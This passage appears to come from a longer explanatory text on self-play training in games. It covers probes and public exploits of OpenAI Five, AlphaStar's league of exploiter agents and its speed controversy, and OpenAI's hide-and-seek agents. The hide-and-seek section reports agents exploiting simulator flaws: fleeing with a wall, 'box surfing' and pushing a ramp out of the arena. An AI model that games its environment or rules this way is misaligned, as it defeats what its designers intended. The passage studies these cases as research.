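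The probes predicted attacks 30 to 90 seconds in advance. Predictions of the bot's own attacks peaked at about version 10,000 of the network, while predictions of enemy attacks kept improving until the final version, 56,000. In the first game against OG, the probes predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In the second, they predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy hero came to defend it.

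Raiman, Zhang and Wolski interpret these results as evidence of planning. Part of the success could have a simpler explanation, because an experienced spectator can often tell which tower will fall next from the positions of the heroes alone. A probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose actions. The changed prediction when a defender appeared fits either reading. (Researchers later applied probes to AlphaZero as well.)

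The team could only guess at the reasons for some of the bots' habits. In a Reddit question session hosted by nadipity, a member of the OpenAI team, a player asked why the bots sometimes placed four wards in the same spot. A colleague answered that the team had "a theory" that the bots were clearing space for other items.

### What outside players found

OpenAI twice let the public try to break its bots. At The International in 2017, players faced the one-on-one bot in more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit:

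- A player could attract newly arrived creeps and lead them around the map again and again. Dozens of them ended up following the player, and the bot's tower eventually fell.
- Two cheap items, orb of venom and wind lace, gave a player enough of an advantage in speed to get an early kill. The player then needed only one more.
- Very skilled players could kill the bot at the start by landing three to five razes in quick succession.

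The last of these is ordinary good play, but the creep trick won by putting the bot in a situation that self-play had never produced. Sumail had called this bot unbeatable. OpenAI thought it could fix the one-on-one bot by adding the missing situations to training, as it had after Pajkatt's win, but it expected a team game to contain too many strange situations to add one by one.

The early team bot also had weaknesses of this kind. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* describes how opponents in August 2018 escaped by turning invisible, and how one of the bot's heroes stood still when Fissure, an ability of the hero Earthshaker, blocked its path with a wall of rock. The final version still had trouble with Fissure and rated Earthshaker a poor choice, though human players disagree.

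OpenAI ran a larger test, OpenAI Five Arena, from April 18 to 21, 2019, to find out whether people could reliably beat the bot that had beaten OG. Anyone could play against it. The bot won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%), and 29 of 3,193 teams beat it at least once. People gave up in 3,140 of the games it won, some before play had properly begun. Excluding those 3,140 games, it won 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came only after 459 games.

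One team won ten of the 42 games the bots lost, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), and ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that those wins were consecutive. If each game had carried the same 0.6% risk of a loss, the chance of the bots losing ten given games would have been about 1 in 10²², so this team had found a method of beating them.

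Its players spread out over the three lanes and avoided fights with the bots, which were strongest in large battles. They killed the bots' creeps before the creeps could reach the team's base, where buildings are much harder to damage without creeps present. They also used invisibility to attack buildings and escape. Once the bots' ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly with items bought for that purpose, and the bots reacted too slowly to defend it.

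Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found an easy exploit like those that work against scripted bots. That seems fair, since a method that only one team in 3,193 used ten times in a row cannot have been easy. But the bots' average win rate of 99.4% mostly reflects teams that played normally and lost, while exploitability depends on the best attack. After three days of searching, people had found one that worked repeatedly.

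Brockman also said that the scripted parts were a clear weakness that more training would not remove, but that the bot could still learn to deal with invisibility. It had not learned to in the eight months since opponents first exploited invisibility, though it played tens of thousands of years of Dota in that time. In self-play, a bot loses games because of a weakness only if one of its copies learns to attack it. OpenAI ended the training run on April 22, the day after the Arena closed, so the winning team never faced a version that had trained against its method.

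## AlphaStar and league training, 2019

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games, which made it better than 84% of ranked human players. It then improved by playing against itself, and reinforcement learning took it to Grandmaster, the game's highest league, in 44 days. The training kept pulling it back toward human play throughout that time. AlphaStar is therefore not a precedent for learning without human data, but DeepMind did measure how much the human games contributed. DeepMind also trained separate agents to look for weaknesses in AlphaStar's play, and OpenAI Five had no such agents.

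In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings and an army. Each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units. As in Dota 2, players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. A player loses when all their buildings are destroyed, and a game lasts about ten minutes. AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, because it must choose what to do, with which units, where, and when to act next.

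### What the human games contributed

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained one network for each race to predict the player's next action, using recorded games from the top 22% of players. They then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by very strong players, which raised the win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 87% to 96%.

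During reinforcement learning, every agent started from this imitating network and was penalized whenever its action probabilities moved away from the network's. In some games, the main agents also received a summary (z) of a strategy from a human game, made up of the first 20 units and buildings the person had made and what they had built over the whole game. The agent earned extra reward for following the summary. For the first 20 units and buildings, this reward depended on the edit distance between the person's list and the agent's, which is the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. If the person built A, B, C and the agent built A, C, the distance was 1.

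Apart from this, the reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaStar got no reward for gathering resources or destroying buildings, and it had no scripts. In effect, AlphaStar used human games in place of a shaped reward like the one OpenAI had written for Dota 2.

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each use of human data mattered:

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
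| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies z as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0, the easiest built-in bot 418 and the elite bot 603. Without human data, the agent rated below the easiest bot. When it started from human data but had no penalty, reinforcement learning improved on pure imitation by only 84 points. Adding the penalty gained another 380 points, so human games provided more than a head start that self-play could have made up later.

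These tests used one map and one race, without exploiters, and stopped after 10¹⁰ training steps. At AlphaStar's usual speed of 50,000 steps a second, that is about 2.3 days, compared with 44 for the full run. They also did not include a version with a shaped reward like OpenAI's. The rating of 149 is good evidence that self-play rewarded only for wins and losses makes little progress in a few days, but it does not show that StarCraft requires human games.

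AlphaStar might have needed far fewer human games. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar system from the Beijing company inspir.ai. Its imitation network's win rate against the elite bot peaked at slightly over 70%, whether it trained on 4,638 games or 105,034. The larger set helped only when the team also increased the number of examples in each training update. Using games from higher-rated players made more of a difference, raising the peak to about 85%.

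### Why random exploration fails

Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) report in *StarCraft II* that their standard reinforcement learning agents reached beginner level in small practice tasks but made no significant progress in the full game.

An agent that has learned to fight with ground units might do better with flying units, but only if it constructs the right buildings, produces the units and uses them well. If it only constructs the buildings, it wastes resources and will probably lose, and training then makes it less likely to construct them again.

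Imitating human play can lead an agent to try strategies it would almost never find by chance. Suppose a new strategy takes 12 unusual decisions and the agent makes each with a probability of 1%. It will carry out the whole strategy in one game out of 10²⁴. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post about an early version, no agent experienced more than 200 years of play, or about 10 million games. If imitation raises the probability of each decision to 50%, the agent will carry out the strategy in one game out of 4,096, or more than 2,000 times in 10 million games. AlphaGo Zero did not need imitation because it could search ahead.

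Even when an agent tries something good, it may not find out. A good attack followed by a blunder still ends in a loss. AlphaStar's developers reduced this problem with a rule they called the upgoing policy update. It credits the action at time t with

G(t) = r(t) + G(t+1) if the next action was at least as good as expected

G(t) = r(t) + V(t+1) otherwise

where r is the reward and V the value function's estimate. Say the estimate is 0 before an attack and 0.4 after it, and the agent then blunders and loses. The final result of −1 would count against the attack. This rule stops at the blunder and credits the attack with 0.4. In tests against fixed opponents, it raised the average win rate from 73% to 82%.

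The value function also received the opponent's hidden information during training, though the policy never did. Without that information, the win rate in the same kind of test was 22% instead of 82%. The developers could provide it because they trained in a simulator, where they controlled both sides and had access to the full state of the game.

### The league

StarCraft is highly non-transitive, so naive self-play can cycle through the same strategies. According to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post, from October 2019, even fictitious play did not produce strong agents. The developers based their solution on how people practice. A good training partner looks for a friend's weaknesses, even with tricks that would fail against anyone else.

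League training therefore uses three types of agent. All three regularly add frozen copies of themselves, which the developers call players, to the league.

| Agent | Opponents | When it is copied | When it is reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents, one per race | 35% current main agents; 50% all saved players; 15% old main players it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
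| Main exploiters, one per race | Current main agents, and sometimes saved versions of them if it wins less than 20% of games | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| League exploiters, two per race | All saved players | After beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a copy, with a 25% chance |

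Each reset returned an exploiter to the network trained to imitate human players, and from there it had to find a new attack. At 50,000 steps a second, a main exploiter had at most about 22 hours to do so. The attack did not have to be sound, because a copy of the exploiter stayed in the league and the main agents had to learn to beat it. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could counter.

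AlphaStar learned to wall off its base with buildings. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that this was especially due to the exploiters, since one of them would probably slip through any gap.

### How the league picks opponents

In fictitious play, an agent wastes many games on past players that it already beats. AlphaStar used prioritized fictitious self-play instead. If x(B) is the share of games that agent A wins against player B, then A meets B with probability

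f(x(B)) / sum of f(x(C)) over all candidates C

The usual choice of f is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which gives a weight of 0 to any player that A always beats. A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and there are three candidates, which A beats in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. Their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. A therefore plays about 1% of its games against the first, 28% against the second and 71% against the third.

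This changes the goal of training. If A wins every game against 99 players but loses 80% of its games to one other, its average win rate is 99.2%, so an agent that maximizes its average gains little by learning to beat that opponent. Under this formula, A plays every game against that opponent until it learns to beat it. OpenAI Five had a similar record against the public, winning 99.4% of its games but losing repeatedly to one team.

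An agent also learns little from games against much stronger opponents. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the developers used f(x) = x × (1 − x). With the same three candidates, the shares are 18%, 50% and 32%, so the agent mostly plays opponents near its own level.

### Forgetting, and the effect of exploiters

Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in the same simplified setting as the tests of human data. For each, they measured the agent's Elo rating and how well it did against the past version of itself that was hardest to beat.

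| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half prioritized past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Naive self-play reached a rating within 21 points of the best. But during training, some earlier version usually beat the current one more than half the time. The agent was forgetting how to beat some earlier versions even as it improved overall, and its rating didn't reflect the forgetting.

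Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The developers also compared whole leagues, using each league's best mixture of players against the other. The score on this measure, which reflects how hard a league is to exploit, rose from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both types of exploiter.

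Some of that gain may come simply from more computing. Zhang and colleagues note that training the extra agents takes much more computing. In *TStarBot-X*, a 2020 study from the Chinese company Tencent, Han, Xiong and colleagues suspected that main agents would do about as well if the games spent training league exploiters were spent training the main agents instead. They did not test this at AlphaStar's scale.

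### The matches against TLO and MaNa

The first public results came from an earlier version, which played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reconstructs the timeline. When asked on November 3, 2018, whether people could play against the program that day, Vinyals replied that it was still a bit early. On December 12, the program beat the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0, although TLO normally plays Zerg. A week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players, by the same score. DeepMind kept both matches secret until January 24, 2019.

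The league behind these matches had run for 14 days. Early on, its agents preferred risky surprise attacks, such as rushing the enemy with Photon Cannons, which are defensive towers. Later agents gave up these attacks, trained more workers than a base normally needs, and sacrificed two Oracles, which are flying units, to disrupt the enemy's economy. TLO said AlphaStar had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of.

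Many players thought AlphaStar had won by clicking faster and more precisely than a person can. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and credited its success to better decisions. But these averages are misleading because professionals make many clicks that do nothing. Korzekwa found that in AlphaStar's second game against MaNa, MaNa was fastest early on, while switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, whereas AlphaStar was fastest in battle, when every action mattered.

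Korzekwa then measured the fastest five-second stretches in games between professionals. In combat, the players typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute, and he could not confirm that anyone exceeded 450. AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. It could also see all the visible parts of the map at once, while human players have to move the camera. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that this was harder to establish than many critics believed. Canaan et al. (2019) went further and argued that no game allows a fair comparison, because AI systems differ from people in too many ways.

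DeepMind had meanwhile trained a version that had to move a camera. After seven days of training, its internal leaderboard rating was over 7,000, well above DeepMind's estimates for TLO and MaNa. MaNa played it live on January 24 and won by exploiting its obviously poor unit management. This was only one game, and the agent had trained for half as long as the ones that had beaten him. Still, the internal rating had not revealed a weakness that a professional could find and use within a single game.

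For the final version, DeepMind still made AlphaStar use the camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, each of which can count as up to three on the game's own counter. It also trained AlphaStar for all three races, and started the league from networks trained to imitate human players instead of reusing agents from earlier experiments. On the public servers, the Protoss agent averaged 187 effective actions per minute against its opponents' 165, but its peak was 587, compared with 1,814 for people.

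Tests also suggested that the final version did not depend on speed. Halving the limit on its action rate lowered its rating by only 4 Elo points, and removing the limit lowered it by 148. The developers suspect that agents trained without a limit focused on refining their control of individual units and learned fewer strategies.

### Forty-four days

The final league trained 12 agents at once, each on 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs, for a total of about 16,900 chip-days. It saved almost 900 players during training. As with AlphaZero, training was fast because it ran in parallel, with 16,000 games in progress at once for each agent.

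DeepMind then had AlphaStar play from anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against European players who had agreed to take part. The service rates players by MMR, Blizzard's version of Elo.

| Training | Games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30 | Average MMR 3,699, above 84% of players |
| 27 days in the league | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| 44 days in the league | 30 more | 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg; above 99.8% of players |

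A rating based on 30 games is imprecise. The Terran and Zerg agents each won 18, which gives a standard error of about 130 points. The middle rating is probably too low, because it was still rising when DeepMind ended the test after people had identified the accounts. The agents may therefore have improved less in the last 17 days than the table suggests.

AlphaStar placed, on average, in the top 0.15% of the roughly 90,000 European players active enough to be ranked, so about 135 people were ahead of it. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not surpass the best human players.

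The 44 days also exclude much of the work. DeepMind had announced its StarCraft project in November 2016, more than two years before the December 2018 matches. Korzekwa (2020), counting AlphaStar's play in those matches as superhuman, estimates that StarCraft programs took about 21 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. But progress over that period was very uneven. According to Vinyals and colleagues, no StarCraft program before AlphaStar had beaten even strong casual players.

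That looks like the sudden final stretch that Yudkowsky pointed to in Go, but it surprised people less. In Korzekwa's informal survey of 20 acquaintances and colleagues, the median respondent had expected a program of this strength around when it appeared. Christiano's explanation for Go may apply here too, since a large laboratory took up a problem that others had spent much less on.

### Smaller leagues

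Several groups tried to repeat the result with less computing. The next table compares how many steps per second each main agent learned from. (The figure for TStarBot-X follows from its number of chips and their speed.)

| System | Races | Human games | Steps per second | Results against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | All three | 971,000 | 50,000 | Grandmaster |
| TStarBot-X, 2020 | Zerg | 309,571 | About 3,700 | Won 13 of 14 games against good amateurs |
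| SCC, 2020 | Terran | 105,034 | 800 | Beat two top professionals 2–0 each |
| ROA-Star, 2023 | Protoss | 120,938 | 11,000 | Won 32 of 60 games against three professionals |

Han and colleagues at Tencent first copied AlphaStar's league as faithfully as they could, with five agents. Within five days, nearly all the agents were building the same few units. An exploiter that restarts from the imitating network needs a lot of practice to catch up with a main agent that never restarts. With AlphaStar's resources, catching up took about a day. Han's team would have needed more than ten days per attempt, and when they shortened the attempts, the exploiters were too weak to be useful.

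The team solved the problem partly by adding human knowledge. Some exploiters started from networks trained to imitate a particular human strategy, and others continued from earlier exploiters instead of starting over. The team also wrote rules for critical situations, such as which building to construct after seeing enemy aircraft. The agents needed this guidance because the team had less computing power for exploration.

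SCC needed no such rules, although it had much less computing power than TStarBot-X. Wang and colleagues used a more efficient network and started some agents as copies of existing ones. But SCC had no limit on its speed and acted much faster than a person can, so its wins over professionals have the same problem as AlphaStar's first matches.

League training has since spread to other games. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker program against a league of its past versions. A new version replaces the league's lowest-rated member if the new version has a higher Elo rating. The program also plays against opponents written by hand to make common human mistakes. These opponents teach it to take advantage of weak play, which is the opposite of the purpose AlphaStar's exploiters served.

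### The league as a monitor

AlphaStar's training system kept a table of how often each player beat every other, which it used to choose opponents. With nearly 900 players, the table covered about 400,000 pairings. It gave the developers a much more detailed record than a rating does. For example, they could see which exploiter was beating a main agent.

Vinyals and colleagues also used the table to count cycles, groups of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million that included an exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. The larger number of exploiters in the league explains little of the difference. If the three main agents contributed about 260 players, as Han and colleagues calculate, about one in 14,000 groups made up only of their players formed a cycle, compared with one in 40 of the other groups. Newer main agents almost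 always beat older ones.

The Nash mixture, the combination of saved players that is hardest for any player in the league to exploit, consisted mostly of recent players. This also suggests that training was not going in circles, since old players would then have kept returning to the mixture. One player entered it on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer players had completely overtaken that player.

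Both of these checks compare the league only with itself. For a more independent test, the developers trained 17 validation agents to follow hand-picked strategies and kept these agents out of the league. The main agents did increasingly well against them. This was a better test of unfamiliar play than OpenAI Five's reference bots, which were mostly its own earlier versions, but it covered only strategies the developers had thought of.

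The main exploiters did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, but the exploiters could also have been getting worse at finding the weaknesses that remained. In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league at Tencent and saw its exploiters become less effective in the same way. Their paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, presents evidence for the second explanation.

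Their own system, ROA-Star, gives many exploiters a specific strategy to work on. Some refine strategies that already work well for the main agent, while others try strategies it has hardly explored. After ten days of training, the researchers tested both leagues' main agents against every saved player from either league. The rebuilt AlphaStar won 70% of its games on average but 1% against its toughest opponent. For ROA-Star, the figures were 84% and 44%. The rebuilt version had far less training than the original, so its 1% is weak evidence of how exploitable the original AlphaStar was. But the result shows that exploiters can stop finding weaknesses while a nearly unbeatable attack still exists.

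A main agent can also learn a misleading pattern from an exploiter. At one point in TStarBot-X's training, a strong exploiter in the league always built a wall and then attacked from the air. The main agent began to build defenses against aircraft whenever its opponent walled off the base, even if it had not yet seen any aircraft.

Human opponents also found weaknesses in AlphaStar. In games that players believed were against it, Korzekwa saw it trap itself in its own base with its buildings, crowd its units into dangerous bottlenecks and stick to tactics that were failing. In the official recordings, according to Huang and colleagues, it rarely scouted and lost easily to cannon rushes. Agents in the first league had favored cannon rushes, and the developers included a validation agent that used them, but testing against it did not reveal how vulnerable AlphaStar would be when people tried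 them.

The Battle.net games were also a weak test of whether AlphaStar could be exploited, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge. AlphaStar played anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study it and plan against it. TLO and MaNa had not had that chance either, because they faced a different agent in each of their 11 games.

Huang and colleagues gave people more time, having three professionals play 20 games each against ROA-Star and encouraging them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star led at first, but its win rate fell as the players became familiar with it, and the matches ended 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10.

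## OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, 2019

In 2019, OpenAI trained agents to play a simulated version of hide-and-seek to find out whether competition alone would lead them to use boxes and ramps as tools, with no reward for touching either. It did, and more than once the agents used the objects in ways that nobody on the team had thought of. Unlike Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II, the game had no expert players or established strategies to compare the agents with, so it was harder to tell what they had learned.

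### The rules

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The arena contains two ramps, three to nine boxes (at least three of them elongated), and walls and rooms that change from game to game. Baker and colleagues built it in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. An agent can move, turn, grab an object just in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents know the position of anything in front of them that isn't hidden from view, and they have 30 distance sensors pointing in all directions.

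A game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, in which the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite reward. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-meter square receives −10.

The agents learned through self-play with PPO, the algorithm used to train OpenAI Five. They all used copies of one network, which learned both hiding and seeking. It had 1.6 million weights, about a hundredth as many as OpenAI Five's. The agents trained without recorded games, scripts or a shaped reward for using objects.

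According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the first versions of the arena had no boundary. The hiders learned to grab a wall during the preparation phase and run away with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it. They gave the agents no advice on how to play, but they did change the game when they disliked how the agents played it.

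### Six strategies

In the final version, the agents went through six stages. The last figure in the table comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others from Baker and colleagues.

| Stage | What the agents learned | Total games played |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them, and hide inside | 25 million |
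| 3. Ramp use | Seekers move a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defense | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers ride to the fort on top of a box | 380 million |
| 6. Surf defense | Hiders lock all the boxes before building the fort | 458 million |

According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers suspected that the fourth stage would be the last, since the hiders had apparently taken away the seekers' only tool. The next new strategy took another 270 million games to appear, well over twice as many as the first four stages together. If the team had stopped at 300 million games, it would have reported four stages and had no reason to expect more. OpenAI later wrote that it "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies.

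Baker and colleagues think the current game will probably not produce a seventh stage. They have some reason to think so, because a hider team that locks every object leaves the seekers none to use. But the same reasoning had seemed to apply earlier, when the seekers could no longer reach the ramps.

### How a seeker can surf on a box

The boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, so a seeker drags an unlocked box next to one of the locked ramps, which cannot be moved but can still be climbed. The seeker walks up the ramp, steps onto the box, grabs it, rides it to the fort and jumps in.

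A person standing on a box could not move it this way. They would have to push backward on the box to move forward, and if they were also holding on to it, the two forces would cancel. In the simulator, the move action applies a force directly to the agent, even when it isn't touching the ground, with no equal and opposite force on anything else. Grabbing ties the box to the agent, so a force F accelerates them together at F / (m + M), ignoring friction, where m is the agent's mass and M is the box's.

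Box surfing was both an exploit of the simulator, as Dharna and colleagues class it, and an inventive use of tools, as Quanta Magazine treats it. The seekers had correctly learned how their world worked, but it differed from ours in this respect, so a real robot that tried the same thing would not move. The hiders found a different flaw, which let them force a ramp through the wall and out of the game by pushing it into a corner of the arena at just the right angle.

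The researchers removed the endless escape but left box surfing in the published game, so the number of stages depends partly on which flaws they chose to fix.

### Trapping the seekers

The second major surprise came from a variant in which the two sides competed over food. Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets over the middle of an empty arena with three hiders, two seekers and seven elongated boxes. Each pellet a seeker collected added 3 points to the seekers' score and subtracted 3 from the hiders'. The hiders had 100 steps to prepare while the seekers could not move. The hiders could not move during the last 60 of the game's 200 steps, so they had to rely on what they had already built.

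The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, after about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in, using two boxes to make the wall more secure. Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed at a distance, then quickly brought a box without blocking the others' way out.

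This is a better solution than the one the researchers had in mind, because a fort around two seekers can be much smaller than a fort around 50 pellets. It was possible because the rules prevented the seekers from acting but did not prevent others from moving them.

The researchers also varied a penalty that kept the hiders away from the outer walls, which in the original variant applied only after the preparation phase. Without the penalty, the hiders learned the trap with half as much training, and one of them stayed inside with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, learning the trap took twice as long, and the hiders used a long box to push the seekers into the corner from a distance. They still did not switch to building the large fort.

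In another variant, the hiders built the kind of fort the researchers wanted, but only when the area they had to enclose was small. They earned food only while hidden, and each pellet they ate reappeared somewhere else in a central square, so a useful fort had to enclose the whole square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build such a fort after 15 billion samples. When the sides were a fifth as long, which made the square's area 44% larger, they needed 45 billion. When the sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. This failure would have been hard to predict from the first two results.

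### What the stages depended on

The main experiment was also sensitive to its settings, especially scale. By default, each PPO update used a batch of 64,000 ten-step snippets of play. With this batch size, the agents took 34 hours and 132 million games to reach ramp defense (compared with 110 million games in the account of the six stages). At that pace, the 270 million games before box surfing would take nearly three days.

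Larger batches shortened the training time considerably. Halving the batch to 32,000 hardly changed the number of games needed, but with 16,000 or 8,000 the agents never reached ramp defense within the number of games OpenAI ran. The likely reason is noise, since the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A quarter of the batch therefore means twice the error, which can hide the small benefit of a trick that rarely succeeds. A group that had only enough compute for the small batches might have concluded that hide-and-seek does not lead to tool use.

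During training, the value function received the positions of all agents and objects, including those hidden from the agent whose future reward it was estimating. When the researchers restricted it to what that agent could see, the agents never progressed beyond using ramps with the same amount of computing. AlphaStar's developers had found a similar effect.

Baker and colleagues also tested how much the stages depended on variety between games:

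| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

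"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" concludes that randomizing the game helps new strategies emerge, but its table supports a narrower claim. With random walls in the arena, varying the team sizes and boxes made no difference to the number of stages. That number fell only when the walls were removed, which changes more than the game's variety. A hider in a room may need to block only a door, while a fort in the open needs boxes on every side. That would explain why teams of up to three still reached the fourth stage without walls, while lone hiders ran away behind boxes they carried as shields.

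None of these runs kept the walls in fixed positions, a test that would have separated the two explanations. The closest case is a simpler version called quadrant, which has one room in a corner of the arena and where only the doors change position. Agents went through the first four stages there, but with only two boxes and one ramp, there may be no further strategies to discover.

The researchers report that some apparently minor choices, such as the minimum number of elongated boxes, could greatly increase the experience agents needed. Learning could also take far longer if each agent had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team. These choices contain no advice on how to play, but people had to experiment to find the ones that worked.

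### Faster versions

The 34-hour figure applies only to OpenAI's 2019 system, and OpenAI did not publish how much hardware it used. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, repeated the experiment in their own training software, with the same game, network and training settings. One of them, Yi Wu, had worked on the original. Their agents reached ramp defense up to three times as fast as OpenAI's when CPUs ran the network during play, and up to five times as fast with GPUs. They attribute this partly to faster software and partly to fresher data, since the games in each batch came from more recent versions of the network. They report only the first four stages, so their results don't show whether box surfing would also have come sooner.

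Mei and colleagues also doubled the size of the arena, and the agents then took almost twice as long to reach ramp defense. Doubling the computing power, to more than 15,000 processor cores, halved the time. But doubling the hardware for the version that used GPUs for play made training no faster, because the extra hardware didn't relieve a bottleneck.

In *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (2023), Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues rewrote the game to run entirely on a GPU. A single consumer GPU simulated 1.9 million steps per second, about 270 times as fast as OpenAI's published code on a 32-thread processor. They estimate, without having completed a run, that one such GPU could get through all the stages in about a day and a half, and reach forts and ramps in under four hours. The estimate assumes 115 billion steps, or 479 million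 games, close to the original's 458 million. Simulating those steps would take about 17 hours, and most of the remaining time would go to running and training the network.

Both groups sped up the computing. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, instead reduced the number of games needed. Their agents went through the four stages of a quadrant version of hide-and-seek with half the experience that ordinary self-play required.

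They explain the idea with a chain of n rock-paper-scissors rounds in which player 1 earns a reward only by winning every round. Random play wins them all once in 3ⁿ attempts, or once in 59,049 for ten rounds, so a learner that always starts at the first round almost never sees the reward. One that starts at the last round wins one time in three and quickly learns what that position is worth. It can then move its starting point back a round at a time, and the total effort grows only in proportion to n.

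In a real game, nobody knows in advance which positions to start from. The method stores positions from earlier games and chooses among them with the weight

w(s) = α × (average change in the value estimates)² + variance of the estimates

where α is a constant and the estimates are the two sides' value functions for position s, both expressed from player 1's point of view. Suppose they were 0.1 and 0.3 at the last check and are now 0.5 and 0.3. The average change is 0.2 and the variance is 0.01, so with α = 1 the weight is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. A position on which both sides agree and whose value has stopped changing gets a weight of 0. While the hiders were learning to build forts, the method mostly chose positions in which they were already inside the room.

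This method works only if the simulator can start a game from any position. It halved the experience needed, while rewriting the simulator increased the speed by a factor of several hundred. In this game at least, ordinary engineering offered much of the potential for faster learning.

### What the measurements could not show

Even if training is fast, people need a way to notice what it has produced. The researchers considered three kinds of measurement, each with a different weakness.

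Reward is an ambiguous measure of progress because one side's gain is the other's loss. If the hiders stay hidden in 60% of the steps that count, they average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per step. If both sides then improve equally, the average stays at 0.2, as it would if neither had learned anything. Reward can even fall while a side improves. After the hiders discovered surf defense, their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often lacked the time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than lone hiders, and teams of three locked 36% more.

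Ratings such as Elo or TrueSkill can show whether agents are improving, but not whether they have found a new strategy or are using an old one better. A seeker that gets better at placing ramps and a seeker that learns to surf could gain the same number of points.

The researchers also recorded how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents had locked, both for the whole game and for the preparation phase. Some stages were easy to see in these figures. When the hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked many more boxes during preparation, and when the seekers learned to use ramps, the ramps moved more afterward.

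Box surfing, which nobody expected, caused only a slight rise in box movement. A seeker riding a box and one dragging it along the ground can produce the same figure. The measurements also left out direction, so a box moving toward a fort counted the same as one moving away from it. Counting the seekers standing on boxes would have revealed box surfing immediately, but someone would have had to think of that measure first. Baker and colleagues expect that designing enough of these measures will become difficult and expensive as simulated worlds grow.

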